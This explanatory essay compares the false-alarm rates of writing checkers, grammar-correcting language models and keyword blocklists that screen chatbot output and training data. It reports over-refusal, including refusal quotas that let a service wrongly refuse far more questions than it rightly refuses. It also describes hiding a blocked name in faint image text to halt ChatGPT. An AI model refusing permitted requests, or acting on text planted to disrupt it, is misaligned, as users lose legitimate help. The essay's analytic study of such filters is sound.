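The cautious prompt scores much worse than the plain one on F1 but slightly better on F0.5. In a text with 1,000 errors, these figures would mean that the plain prompt fixes 469 and makes 566 unwanted changes, while the cautious one fixes 276 and makes 213 unwanted changes. The cautious prompt avoids 353 false alarms but misses 193 more errors, so a learner who wants to hear about every mistake might reasonably prefer the plain one.

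### Language models that correct too much

Older checkers flagged a phrase, whereas a language model usually returns a new version of the whole sentence. Its false alarms are therefore unnecessary changes, which researchers call over-correction. For example, it might change "She started to run when she saw the bus" to "She began running as soon as she spotted the bus".

Whether such a change is wrong depends on what the checker is meant to do. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) distinguishes minimal edits, which change only what is needed to make a text grammatical, from fluency edits, which aim to make it sound like a native speaker wrote it. The rewritten bus sentence is a false alarm by the minimal standard but may be an improvement by the fluency standard. Most of the precision figures for language models use the minimal standard. They also come from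 automatically comparing the model's corrections with those made by human annotators, so a good correction can count against the model if no annotator thought of it.

With the plain prompt, Karpo and Chernodub got high recall and poor precision from all seven models they tried, including commercial ones from early 2026 such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Asking for minimal edits raised the F0.5 score of every model except Claude Opus, whose score barely changed, but recall fell by 6 to 22 points. The models also edited less when they received many sentences at once instead of one at a time. Karpo and Chernodub hypothesize that this is because the model's attention is spread more thinly over a longer text.

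Their best combination of prompt and batching, with Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro, scored 78.3 on a standard test of student essays, compared with 78.7 for the best single model trained specially for the task. The Gemini prompt listed what to leave alone as well as what to fix, and one of its five examples was a sentence that needed no change. The specialised model's trainers had likewise gradually increased the share of training sentences that needed no edits. Earlier developers had often removed error-free sentences from their training data.

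Better examples in the prompt can help too. In *Encode Errors* (2026), a method for choosing them cut the unwanted changes a small Llama model made to Romanian text from 1,603 to 1,153, while recall stayed about the same. Asking a second model to revise the corrections was less successful. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025), researchers gave GPT models an over-corrected and a cautious version of each sentence, with the differences marked, and asked them to combine the best of both. This raised recall but lowered precision.

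Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the changes that appeared in enough of the versions. The idea is that real corrections recur more often than unneeded ones, because there are few ways to fix a missing article and many ways to polish a sentence. They tested this on three collections of English with different amounts of error. Before voting, two small open models scored as follows.

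| Text | Gemma 2: precision | Gemma 2: recall | Llama 3.1: precision | Llama 3.1: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (fewest errors) | 29.4% | 63.9% | 19.8% | 61.5% |
| Student essays | 58.4% | 64.4% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| Text corrected for fluency (most changes needed) | 72.5% | 65.0% | 65.6% | 59.8% |

Each model found about the same share of the errors in every set, but its precision more than doubled from the web pages to the fluency set. Part of that rise comes from a looser standard, because the fluency set's annotators had made fluency edits themselves. The most likely cause of the difference in precision between the web pages and the essays is how often errors occur in each. Voting raised Llama's precision on the web pages from 19.8% to 37.9% but cut its recall by nearly half.

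Checkers have become much better at finding errors. Word 6.0 correctly diagnosed 21% of the errors in Gaynor's student essay. A model that Goto and colleagues tested, trained specifically for correction, fixed 65% of the errors in their student essays, and 76% of its changes were right. The essays were different, and Gaynor's was unusually full of mistakes, but the gap is too big for that to explain all of it. On the web pages, 43% of the same model's changes matched the annotators' corrections.

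## What did writers do about the false alarms?

Gingrich (1983), in *The UNIX Writer's Workbench Software: Results of a Field Study*, followed 28 staff at two Bell System sites while they used the programs in their jobs. Fourteen were course developers and instructors, who spent about 75% of their time writing and editing. Eleven were technical staff, who spent about a third of their time on it, and three were clerks. After two days of training and a week of practice, they used the programs for ten weeks. The software logged every run and prompted the user to rate the output from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful).

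The log doesn't show which flags led to changes, so it can't confirm the 50–75% acceptance rate that Cherry and Vesterman reported. Logged runs fell from 207 in the first week to 33 in the tenth. Gingrich thought the novelty might have worn off, or the writers might have had less to edit by then. The average rating was still a fairly good 3.8.

Users rated the diction program poorly when they ran it by itself. The course developers gave it 2.4 and the technical group gave it 2.0, compared with averages of 3.6 and 4.0 for all the programs. These ratings come from only eight runs by the course developers and probably three by the technical group. The scanned ratings table shows 34 runs for the technical group, but only 3 fits both the table's total and the 11 diction runs logged after the practice week. Most users saw diction's flags inside the output of two larger packages, which also checked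 spelling and punctuation. Both groups rated those packages at about 4, but they may have liked the spelling checks and put up with the rest.

Some participants said in interviews that they found diction's advice hard to apply because they didn't know the principle behind a flag or couldn't tell how the program had evaluated their sentence. A writer in that position can't easily tell a false alarm from a correct flag, though these participants weren't complaining specifically about false alarms.

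### Four timed edits

Gingrich also gave each participant four 300-word passages to edit, with ten minutes for each. Every passage contained 20 planted errors, including six wordy phrases from the diction list, and the programs could find 17 of the 20. Participants had the programs' output in only one of the four sessions. The results are for the 21 people who completed all four sessions.

| Session | Output attached | Errors found |
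|---|---|---|
| Before training | No | 27.1% |
| After training | No | 27.5% |
| End of the study | Yes | 40.8% |
| Three weeks later | No | 30.9% |

With the programs' output, participants found about eight errors instead of five or six, but they still missed more than half of the errors the programs had flagged. Three weeks later, without the output, they did only slightly better than before the study. Gingrich concluded that writers had to keep using the programs to get the benefit.

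Gingrich had planted the three errors that the programs couldn't find, such as a verb that disagreed with its subject, to see whether people would stop looking for such errors. Participants did tend to overlook them when they had the output. Several said they had spent their time matching the output to the passage and hadn't read the passage through. Participants also marked far fewer sexist usages than in any other session, although the programs had flagged them. Those flags came last in the output, so people had probably run out of time. It is therefore hard to tell over-reliance from haste, and Gingrich wrote that she didn't know whether the programs made people miss more of the other errors.

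The programs also changed what people believed about their own writing. Before the study, about 85% of the course developers said that there was no right or wrong number of passive sentences, or that they couldn't judge how many they had. Afterwards none of them said this, and half thought their drafts had too many passives while the other half thought the number was right. In the technical group, more than half at first said that their number was right or that they couldn't answer, but by the end 60% thought they had too many or too few. Gingrich had no independent judges of the documents, so nobody knows whether the new opinions were more accurate.

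The editing tests used planted errors, and nobody counted how often a flag led participants to change acceptable text. Later studies and classroom reports give more detail on this and describe four main responses to false alarms: writers ignored the tool or switched it off, customised it, accepted its wrong suggestions, or rewrote good text until the flag went away.

### Ignoring the flags or switching the tool off

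In the mid-1980s, Robert Gosselink taught report writing with the Writer's Workbench at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In *The Use of Wordprocessing and Writer's Computer Programs in Report Writing*, he reports that some students ran the spelling program but avoided the diction and style programs. They told him they resented criticism from a machine, especially when the professor had found no fault. The best writers in one class used the programs but told him they did not hesitate to resist the suggestions.

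Most of the students who stopped using the Workbench probably did so for reasons other than false alarms. In the term after Gosselink's first trial, nobody who knew another word processor went back to the Unix system that ran the Workbench. He blamed the shortage of free terminals and the awkward software.

People may also give up on a tool because it prints too much, even if the output is correct. Gingrich had strongly recommended a program that listed every acronym in a document. The course developers found the lists too long, and none of them used the program after the third week.

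Writers who ignore flags also miss some good advice. In *The Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Feedback and Students' Responses to It*, Lavolette, Polio and Kahng followed 32 students who each wrote four essays with Criterion, the ETS program. The researchers judged 75% of its error codes correct, and the students responded to 73% of the correct ones. They responded to more of the codes as the semester went on, which suggests that the wrong codes hadn't led them to stop reading the feedback.

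When word processors began to check grammar during typing, the flags became harder to ignore. In *The Politics of the Program* (2002), Tim McGee and Patricia Ericsson argued that Word's constant checking pulls a writer's attention to surface errors when it should be on ideas. They also pointed out that the checker was on by default on millions of computers, so it had more chances to teach grammar than English teachers did. The University of Auckland's *Microsoft Word & its grammar checker (MSGC)*, a guide for teachers and students that draws on their article, advises writers to switch the checker off until they have finished a draft and revised it once. That seems sensible, because the writer avoids false alarms while drafting and still gets the correct flags later. However, McGee and Ericsson were writing about teaching, and their criticism doesn't show how many people switched the checker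 off.

### Customising the tool

Editors and teachers had good reason to customise the Workbench, because they would otherwise see the same false alarm many times. *Improving systems documentation using an online copy editor*, which describes three years of editing computer manuals with the Workbench at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends user-defined dictionaries to fit the tool to an editor's purposes and style. At Colorado State University, more than 4,000 students a year used the programs, so one person's work on a list could spare hundreds of students the same false alarm. *Computers come of age in writing instruction* (Smith, Kiefer and Gingrich, 1984) reports that the business faculty there adapted the Workbench for their own students, and the teachers of intensive English adapted it for international students.

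Gosselink warned that teachers who edit the phrase list can "give computer authority to personal preferences", and a student cannot tell the teacher's dislikes from the original entries. He thought that teachers who knew of the danger could guard against it.

The Bell System staff customised too, at least for spelling. During the ten weeks they ran the program that added words to a personal spelling dictionary 54 times, but never after the seventh week. The technical group rated it 4.9, one of their highest scores. The staff may have stopped because their dictionaries already held most of the names and technical terms they needed, but by then they were also using all the programs less.

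Word made customising harder. *Strategic Error as Style* (Smith, 2016), a dissertation on Word's grammar checker, describes the 2013 version. When a user right-clicked on a suspected misspelling, Word offered to ignore that word throughout the document or add it to the dictionary. For a suspected grammar error, it offered only "Ignore" or "Ignore Once", and Smith couldn't tell whether "Ignore" covered later cases of the same kind. To turn off a rule for good, the user had to find a menu behind several vaguely named pages. Smith thought many regular users didn't know about even the simplest controls.

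### Accepting wrong suggestions

In October 2005, The New York Times reviewed the first episode of Stephen Colbert's comedy show and printed his invented word "truthiness" as "trustiness". Oxford University Press (2007) pointed out that "trustiness" was Microsoft Word's first suggested replacement for "truthiness", which wasn't in its dictionary. Somebody at the newspaper presumably accepted the suggestion.

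Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues tested how often people make this kind of mistake. In their 2005 study, 65 American university students edited a business letter in Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it flagged, and five errors that it missed. The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker halves by their scores on the verbal part of a standard admissions test.

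The checker helped both the stronger and the weaker half of the students fix the errors that Word flagged, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones. Both halves did much worse on the correct passages with the checker on, because they followed its advice and spoiled good text. Verbal skill made no significant difference to how much they were harmed. With the checker on, the stronger students also left uncorrected about twice as many of the errors that Word missed, which brought them down to the level of the weaker students. They seem to have assumed that unmarked text was correct.

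One bad suggestion can lead to another. In the correct sentence "Multiple regression was run", Word suggested changing "regression" to "regressions". If the writer accepted, Word would then flag "was" and suggest "were". The result, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical and raises no further flags, but it describes a different analysis.

The San Mateo Daily Journal reported the totals for the study's 33 undergraduates.

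| Verbal scores | Average errors, checker off | Average errors, checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 16 |
| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

The averages of 16 and 17 are higher than the 15 test items in the letter, so they may include errors that students introduced.

These totals make the checker look worse than it would be in ordinary use. On the test items, only half of its flags were right, and it caught half of the real errors. If the letter had contained 15 errors that Word could find and one false alarm, the students would probably have done better with the checker on. The experiment is better evidence of how people treat a wrong flag than of whether they should use a checker.

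### Rewriting good text to silence a flag

Some flags come with no suggested correction. Word 2013, for example, labelled sentence fragments but didn't suggest rewrites, because the program couldn't determine what the writer meant to say. Users who don't know they can click the coloured line for more information don't even learn the name of the problem. Smith suspects that such users "may simply keep rewriting their sentences" until the line disappears. This is plausible, but she was analysing the program's design and had no observations of users doing this.

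*Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, by Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, comes closer to measuring it. The study looked at science essays about roller coasters by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). A program called PyrEval checked each essay for six ideas, such as the relation between height and energy, and gave the student a chart showing which ideas it had found. Students then revised their essays and resubmitted them.

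PyrEval flagged 105 ideas as missing from the first drafts of 60 students. Dey and colleagues found that 24 of those ideas were there, so 77% of the flags were right. They call the 24 mistakes false negatives because the program failed to detect ideas that were present, but for the students these were false alarms. The students revised the idea in 22 of the 24 cases (92%), although they knew that the feedback might be wrong and the chart included the program's estimate of its own accuracy.

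From the published totals, the students seem to have revised in response to only about 58 of the 81 correct flags, or 72%, so they were more likely to act on a false alarm than on a correct flag. This is possibly because a student who has already explained an idea can easily explain it again, while a student who left it out may not understand it. Twenty-four cases are too few to be sure of the difference. The students spent effort on the unneeded revisions, but the researchers didn't judge whether those revisions made the essays worse.

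Teachers can cause the same kind of rewriting by turning a program's statistics into targets. Gosselink suggested that his students keep forms of "to be" below 1% of their words. The sample STYLE report in his article is for a paper of 3,517 words with 36 of these verbs, just over the limit. Its writer would have had to remove one to meet the target, even if all 36 were in good sentences. Gosselink recognised that such arbitrary limits "may prove unwise". He also worried that the programs might have a "levelling influence", encouraging fine writers to conform as well as helping poor writers improve.

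### Do novices and second-language writers suffer most?

False alarms probably do the most harm to people who can't recognise them. According to research summarised in Liberty University's handout on Grammarly, less experienced writers felt overwhelmed by the feedback and tended to accept inaccurate advice when they didn't know the grammar rule involved. Gosselink's best writers, by contrast, were happy to overrule the program. The Spanish student in Yu and Davies's study also acted on far more of Grammatik's messages than the native English speaker did.

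*Native and non-native speakers' reaction to Grammarly-flagged errors* (El Ebyary, 2022) recorded the screens of six students at a British university while each wrote a short essay. The three Chinese students accepted all 40 of Grammarly's suggestions. The three British students accepted 54 of 62, rejected four and left four unanswered. The four they left unanswered all flagged the passive voice. The Chinese students got two passive-voice flags and accepted both.

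This fits the idea that second-language writers defer more to the tool, but it is weak evidence that false alarms hurt them more. The study had only six participants, and one British student accounted for 36 of the British students' 62 flags and five of the eight they didn't accept. El Ebyary didn't sort the suggestions into right and wrong. The Chinese students accepted all 40 of their flags, which was the right choice if every flag was correct. The British students still accepted 87% of theirs, although one of them had said beforehand that Grammarly sometimes underlines correct English.

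Galletta's results are the best evidence against the claim, because his team knew which flags were wrong. The stronger students accepted bad advice about as readily as the weaker ones, and the checker did more harm to their work overall. Among the undergraduates, it added an average of 11 errors for the stronger half and about 5 for the weaker half. However, all the participants were university students, so even the weaker half may have been fairly good at English. The study also doesn't compare native speakers with second-language writers.

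Second-language writers don't accept every flag, either. The students in Lavolette and colleagues' study left many correct flags alone, perhaps because they didn't understand them, didn't know how to fix the errors or didn't think fixing them was worth the time.

Skill probably helps a writer who stops to think about a flag, but I don't think this evidence shows that it protects writers reliably. Galletta's stronger students may have had the knowledge to reject the bad advice and not used it. The claim is plausible but unproven for novices. For second-language writers, none of these studies settled it by showing them and native writers the same wrong flags.

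### When is it worth checking a flag?

A simple calculation helps explain why writers respond so differently. Suppose a writer gains one point for acting on a correct flag, loses one point for acting on a false alarm, and loses 0.2 points for checking a flag carefully enough to tell the difference. The table shows the average gain per flag.

| Precision of the tool | Accept every flag | Check every flag | Switch the tool off |
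|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |

A writer can reasonably accept flags without much thought when nearly all of them are right, though this will sometimes spoil a good sentence, and does best to switch the tool off when nearly all are wrong. Checking each flag is worthwhile only between these extremes, where the diction tool and most of the older grammar checkers probably fell. Writers may also misjudge how often the flags are right. Someone who has seen a spelling checker correctly flag 50 typing errors may trust its advice on grammar more than it deserves.

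Skill matters because it makes checking easier. If a novice has to look up a rule for every flag, and checking subtracts 0.6 points instead of 0.2, then checking is never the best choice. The novice does better to accept everything from a tool that is usually right and switch off one that is usually wrong. A skilled writer under time pressure may be in the same position, as Gingrich's participants perhaps were with ten minutes for each passage.

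Writers also have less reason to check flags if they are penalized for rejecting them. At a precision of 70%, checking gains 0.5 points per flag and accepting everything gains 0.4. If the writer loses another half point for every rejection, checking gains only 0.35, and accepting everything is better. Gosselink's best writers could reject a flag with almost no penalty because a person marked their reports. The eighth-graders had to submit their revised essays to the same program that had raised the false alarm, so a student who left a correct explanation alone could expect the program to report it missing again.

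## Where do blocklists screen AI text today, and how often are they wrong?

A company can now use ready-made phrase blocklists on its chatbot. LiteLLM, software that relays requests between a company's applications and language models, includes a keyword filter that runs on the company's own machines. The filter comes with lists for subjects such as violence, self-harm, insults and medical advice, and the company can add its own words.

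### How a keyword filter runs

Products differ in what they count as a match. PromptGate matches a listed string anywhere, even inside a longer word. LiteLLM's ready-made lists match single words only as whole words, but they match phrases as plain strings. Both ignore capitalization. The table applies the two rules to invented sentences, using the entry "secret" from an example in PromptGate's manual and the invented entry "make a bomb".

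| Entry | Text | PromptGate's rule | LiteLLM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "secret" | Ask the secretary for a key. | False alarm | No flag |
| "secret" | The secret of good pastry is cold butter. | False alarm | False alarm |
| "make a bomb" | You can make a bombe from ice cream and sponge. | False alarm | False alarm |

Whole-word matching prevents the false alarm on "secretary", just as the blanks around DICTION's entries kept "the" from matching "therefore". The frozen dessert sets off LiteLLM's rule because the program doesn't check that a matched phrase ends at the end of a word. Whole-word matching doesn't prevent the false alarm on the pastry, because its name is a listed word used with a different meaning. It also misses "secrets" unless the list includes the plural.

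LiteLLM can search the user's request before the model receives it, the finished answer before the reader sees it, or each piece of the answer as the model produces it. Checking piece by piece suits chatbots that display an answer while the model is still writing, but a filter that checks each piece separately would miss "lethal dose" if one piece ended with "lethal" and the next began with "dose". When a match comes late in the answer, the reader has also already seen the beginning. Checking only the finished answer avoids both problems, but the reader has to wait for it.

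After a match, the filter can block the text and send the application an error message, or mask the listed word by replacing it with a tag. A false alarm does less harm with masking, because the reader of the pastry recipe would lose one word instead of the whole recipe. LiteLLM also has a logging mode, which records what the filter would have done without changing the text.

Each entry in LiteLLM's lists has a severity, and the company using the list sets the minimum severity needed to block text. A list can also include exception phrases, which serve the same purpose as DICTION's "~" entries. According to the documentation, the lists for biased language "may generate false positives on legitimate discussions". LiteLLM recommends a high threshold for racial bias because news and teaching materials may discuss race. The documentation gives no false-positive rate.

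The filter can also screen pictures by searching descriptions that a second model writes. In LiteLLM's example, the word "weapon" in a description blocks the request, so the filter could presumably block a photograph of a museum's sword collection.

Users can't always find out which word triggered a filter. PromptGate's error message includes the word, which makes a false alarm easy to recognise, but its manual warns that this reveals part of the list. The best-known output blocklist didn't show users the word.

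### The names ChatGPT couldn't print

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT would not print the name "David Mayer". According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, erased the text already displayed and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response."

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traces this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's interface for developers, so the block was in the ChatGPT product, not the model. Users found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

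Hood's name was probably the first that ChatGPT blocked. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, an American law professor. Ars Technica inferred that the other names were blocked because of similar complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objects that this was speculation. It suggests that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, was blocked because he asked OpenAI to delete his data, and says that nobody seemed to know why Faber, a television news anchor, was on the list. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said he had never asked for a block.

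OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, and it removed the block within days. The other names stayed blocked and could also cause false alarms. If the aim was to stop ChatGPT from inventing crimes, a filter on "Brian Hood" is too broad, because it also blocks true statements about the mayor and every statement about anyone else with that name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. The filter also missed some likely targets, since ChatGPT didn't stop at the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

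Because the filter matched a fixed string, anyone who knew the string could trigger it. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could perhaps have hidden a blocked name in a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) describes David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester whose name a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used as an alias. The shared name disrupted his travel, bank transactions and academic post until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI wouldn't say whether this was connected to ChatGPT's block on the name.

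Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many answers the filter stopped. With so few names on the list, it was probably a tiny share, but an average over all users doesn't show how the errors were distributed. For a user named David Mayer who wanted ChatGPT to write a letter signed with his name, the false alarm rate was close to 100%.

### China's keyword library

In China, keyword lists are part of the safety rules for AI services offered to the public. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, directs providers to filter all their training data for illegal and "unhealthy" content. It lists keywords, classifiers and manual checks as ways to do so.

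The standard also allows keyword checks when a provider samples a website or dataset before using it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or unhealthy, the provider can't use that source at all. False alarms could therefore exclude a whole source rather than one document. If a provider relied on keywords alone, and its list wrongly flagged 6% of acceptable pages, it would have to reject a website even if every page on it was acceptable.

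The standard grew out of technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024. The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has separate sections on a keyword library and on test questions for refusals. The library had to contain at least 10,000 keywords, about half as many as the school filter that Fei and colleagues built. According to a summary of the current standard by Tech Jack Solutions, the library must cover 17 categories of risk, and providers must update it every week.

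A provider could meet a rule like that with a very broad list, so the authorities also limit wrongful refusals. Under the current standard, a service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. The 2024 requirements said a service had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

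The second limit is a maximum false alarm rate of 5% per question. Suppose a service should refuse 10 of every 1,000 questions and only just meets both limits. It will correctly refuse 9 or 10 questions and wrongly refuse about 50, so only about one in six of its refusals will be correct.

These figures are targets for a whole service, including refusals by the model itself, so they don't measure how often the keyword lists are wrong. The harmless test questions were supposed to cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system and history, so a service that refuses 5% of them probably refuses a smaller share of everyday questions.

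### Lists of overused AI phrases

The closest successors to the diction tool are lists used to improve a model's style. Language models overuse certain words and phrases, often called "slop". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that can keep more than 8,000 of them out of a model's writing.

To choose the blocklist entries, the researchers had each model write 2,000 responses to creative writing prompts from Reddit, then divided each phrase's frequency in those responses by its frequency in human writing. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, and the words "heart hammered ribs" (as in "her heart hammered against her ribs") 1,192 times as often. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common in AI text as in human writing.

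These ratios give a rough idea of precision. Suppose people use a phrase about as often as good writing needs it. If a model uses it 6.3 times as often as people do, about five of every six uses are surplus, and a flag on the sixth is a false alarm. For "heart hammered ribs", fewer than one flag in a thousand would be wrong. Cherry and Vesterman defended DICTION with much the same argument, that writers used its phrases too often.

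But the ratios come from fiction, and they don't show which uses are surplus. Elara is also a moon of Jupiter, so flagging the name in a list of Jupiter's moons would be wrong. A patient may need to be told "It's not a virus, it's a bacterium", even though the sentence fits the pattern for "It's not X, it's Y".

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A simple way to ban a word is to forbid its first token, but this can cause many more false alarms than DICTION did. If the model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", banning it this way also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat".

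Paech and colleagues' program instead waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and has the model choose again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Here s is the strength of the ban, from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a complete ban). At s = 0.2, the program divides the probability by 100. In a fantasy story, the model might give "tapestry" a probability of 60%, which leaves 40% for the alternatives. The ban reduces the 60% to 0.6%, so the model will almost always choose another word. If the user has asked for an essay about tapestries, the word might have a probability of 99.9%. The ban reduces this to about 1%, but the alternatives together have only 0.1%, so the model still chooses "tapestry" about ten times out of eleven. If the model chooses the word again, the program leaves it in.

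This serves the same purpose as an exception pattern, but nobody has to identify the acceptable contexts in advance, because the model's probabilities show when a listed word is hard to replace.

On Gemma, the program removed every listed phrase, and another AI model rated the resulting stories slightly better than the originals. With 8,000 entries, the method that forbids first tokens reduced the quality score to 28 out of 100 and made the text repetitive and incoherent. The better method, which goes back and chooses again, cut writing speed by 69% to 96%.

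To avoid that drawback, Paech and colleagues also trained models not to use the listed phrases. The training removed 83% to 92% of them with almost no loss of quality. But a user of the trained model can't take a phrase off the list, as a writer could with "terminate" in DICTION.

The evaluation didn't count false alarms. Its good ratings suggest that wrong flags did little harm to the stories, probably because there is nearly always another way to describe a frightened character without losing any of the story. A factual answer that needs the exact word would be a harder test.

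### How often was the "Deep Ignorance" list wrong?

There are few public figures on how often output filters are wrong, because the companies that run them hold the logs and have little reason to publish their mistakes. The best measurements come from researchers who filter training data, and the most detailed are in *Deep Ignorance*, by a team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford.

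The team wanted to train a model with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons. They built the blocklist by using a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in general text from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics. They then used Llama to check whether each term was relevant on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in the unwanted ones, so for some terms, more than half of the occurrences were in harmless papers.

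The final list had 6,178 terms. Some are very specific, such as "canarypox virus", but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", are common in ordinary biology. The list flagged only documents that contained at least two of the terms, but that was still 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million of 410 million.

The team tested the list on two sets of labelled documents and published its precision and recall. Readers can use these to calculate the number of false alarms and the false alarm rate.

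| | Mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions | The same documents plus web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Acceptable documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Recall | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Precision | 58.3% | 44.0% |
| False alarms (calculated) | about 6,860 | about 13,500 |
| False alarm rate (calculated) | 53% | 69% |

The list flagged nearly everything it was meant to flag, but also more than half of the acceptable documents. These rates are far higher than those of the diction tool or the grammar checkers in Gaynor's test. They don't apply to ordinary text, because most of the acceptable documents in the smaller set were biology papers or texts based on them. General biology papers share much of their vocabulary with papers on dangerous viruses.

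The web pages that the team added to the larger set are an even less typical sample, because the list had already flagged all of them. Llama classified 6,637 of them as acceptable, so each of those had to count as a false alarm. They account for the whole increase in false alarms from 6,860 to 13,500. The rise from 53% to 69% therefore comes from how the team chose the pages and doesn't mean the list does worse on web pages than on biology papers.

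Those pages came from a larger collection that gives a better idea of how the list performs on ordinary text. Llama classified only about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged web pages as being on the unwanted topics. If those pages were typical, the list would flag 84 of every 1,000 web pages, about 10 rightly and 74 or 75 wrongly, for a precision of 11% and a false alarm rate of about 7.5%.

The list's false alarm rate of 7.5% is per document, while DICTION's estimated 4–8% and the 5–12% of Gaynor's four packages are per sentence, so the list's rate per sentence must be much lower. Its precision is still far worse than DICTION's 50–75%, mainly because dangerous biology is much rarer on the web than wordiness is in technical reports.

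The estimate has two weaknesses. The team doesn't explain how it selected the 75,000 pages, and Llama, the model used as the judge, had also helped write the list. It could have been too strict or too lenient about what counted as dangerous.

### What a second check released

The second stage of training used a smaller collection of 89 million documents with more scientific text, and the team added a classifier to recheck the documents the blocklist flagged. The blocklist alone flagged 9.36% of the collection. The classifier cleared nearly half of those, so the two together removed 4.96% of the collection.

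The size of that reduction depended on the classifier's threshold. The classifier gave each document a score from 0 to 1, and the team removed everything above 0.0105 because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. With a threshold of 0.5, the list and classifier together removed only 2.02%. A learned classifier also makes mistakes, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the other documents were harmless.

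Even after the second check, the filter wrongly removed a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The team examined a few random examples from each source and thought most of the documents removed from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably false alarms. They concluded that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates".

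These mistakes did little measurable harm. The model trained on unfiltered text averaged 56.1% on four tests of general knowledge and language. The model trained on text filtered by the list alone averaged 55.5%, and the one whose second-stage data also went through the classifier averaged 57.9%. Plenty of other text was available to replace what the filters removed.

### A blocklist for writing about AI

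*Alignment Pretraining* used a blocklist with a wider target, meant to remove most writing about AI from the training data. The paper examined whether models behave worse after training on text about badly behaved AI. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for the next stage.

The list had 685 terms in nine categories. Any one of 221 terms was enough to flag a document, including "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "transformer". The other 464 triggered a flag only if a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from another category, such as "dangerous" or "kills", both appeared anywhere in the document. The list would therefore flag a review that praised a robot vacuum cleaner and later mentioned a dangerous staircase. It would also flag an electrician's guide to replacing a transformer.

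The combination rule is stricter than the two-term rule in *Deep Ignorance* in one way, because two words for robots don't trigger a flag. But its words, such as "robot" and "dangerous", appear on far more harmless pages than terms like "canarypox virus" do.

The researchers didn't report the list's precision, but the share of data it flagged limits its false alarm rate. Unless a large part of the web is about AI, a list that flags 9.3% of documents can't wrongly flag much more than 9.3% of the acceptable ones.

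The number of false alarms depends on what the filter is meant to remove. In this experiment, it was correct to flag a neutral article about neural networks, because the researchers wanted to remove general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines. It would be a false alarm for a developer who wanted to remove only the stories. The researchers considered their list "likely unsuitable for production training runs".

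### Two older word lists

Two earlier studies looked at lists of offensive words, which resemble the lists in current output filters more than lists of virus names do. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a public list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three people labelled each of about 25,000 tweets. The majority label was hate speech for only about 5% of the tweets, offensive but not hate speech for about three-quarters, and neither for about 17%.

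The list's precision was therefore about 5% for a rule against hate speech, but it would be about 80% for a rule against offensive language in general. This gap fits Zhang and colleagues' distinction between wording and intent. Every tweet in the study contained a listed term, so the study doesn't show how many acceptable tweets the list would flag or how much hate speech it would miss.

When Google assembled C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models, it dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the dropped pages by subject and found that only about 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law and politics.

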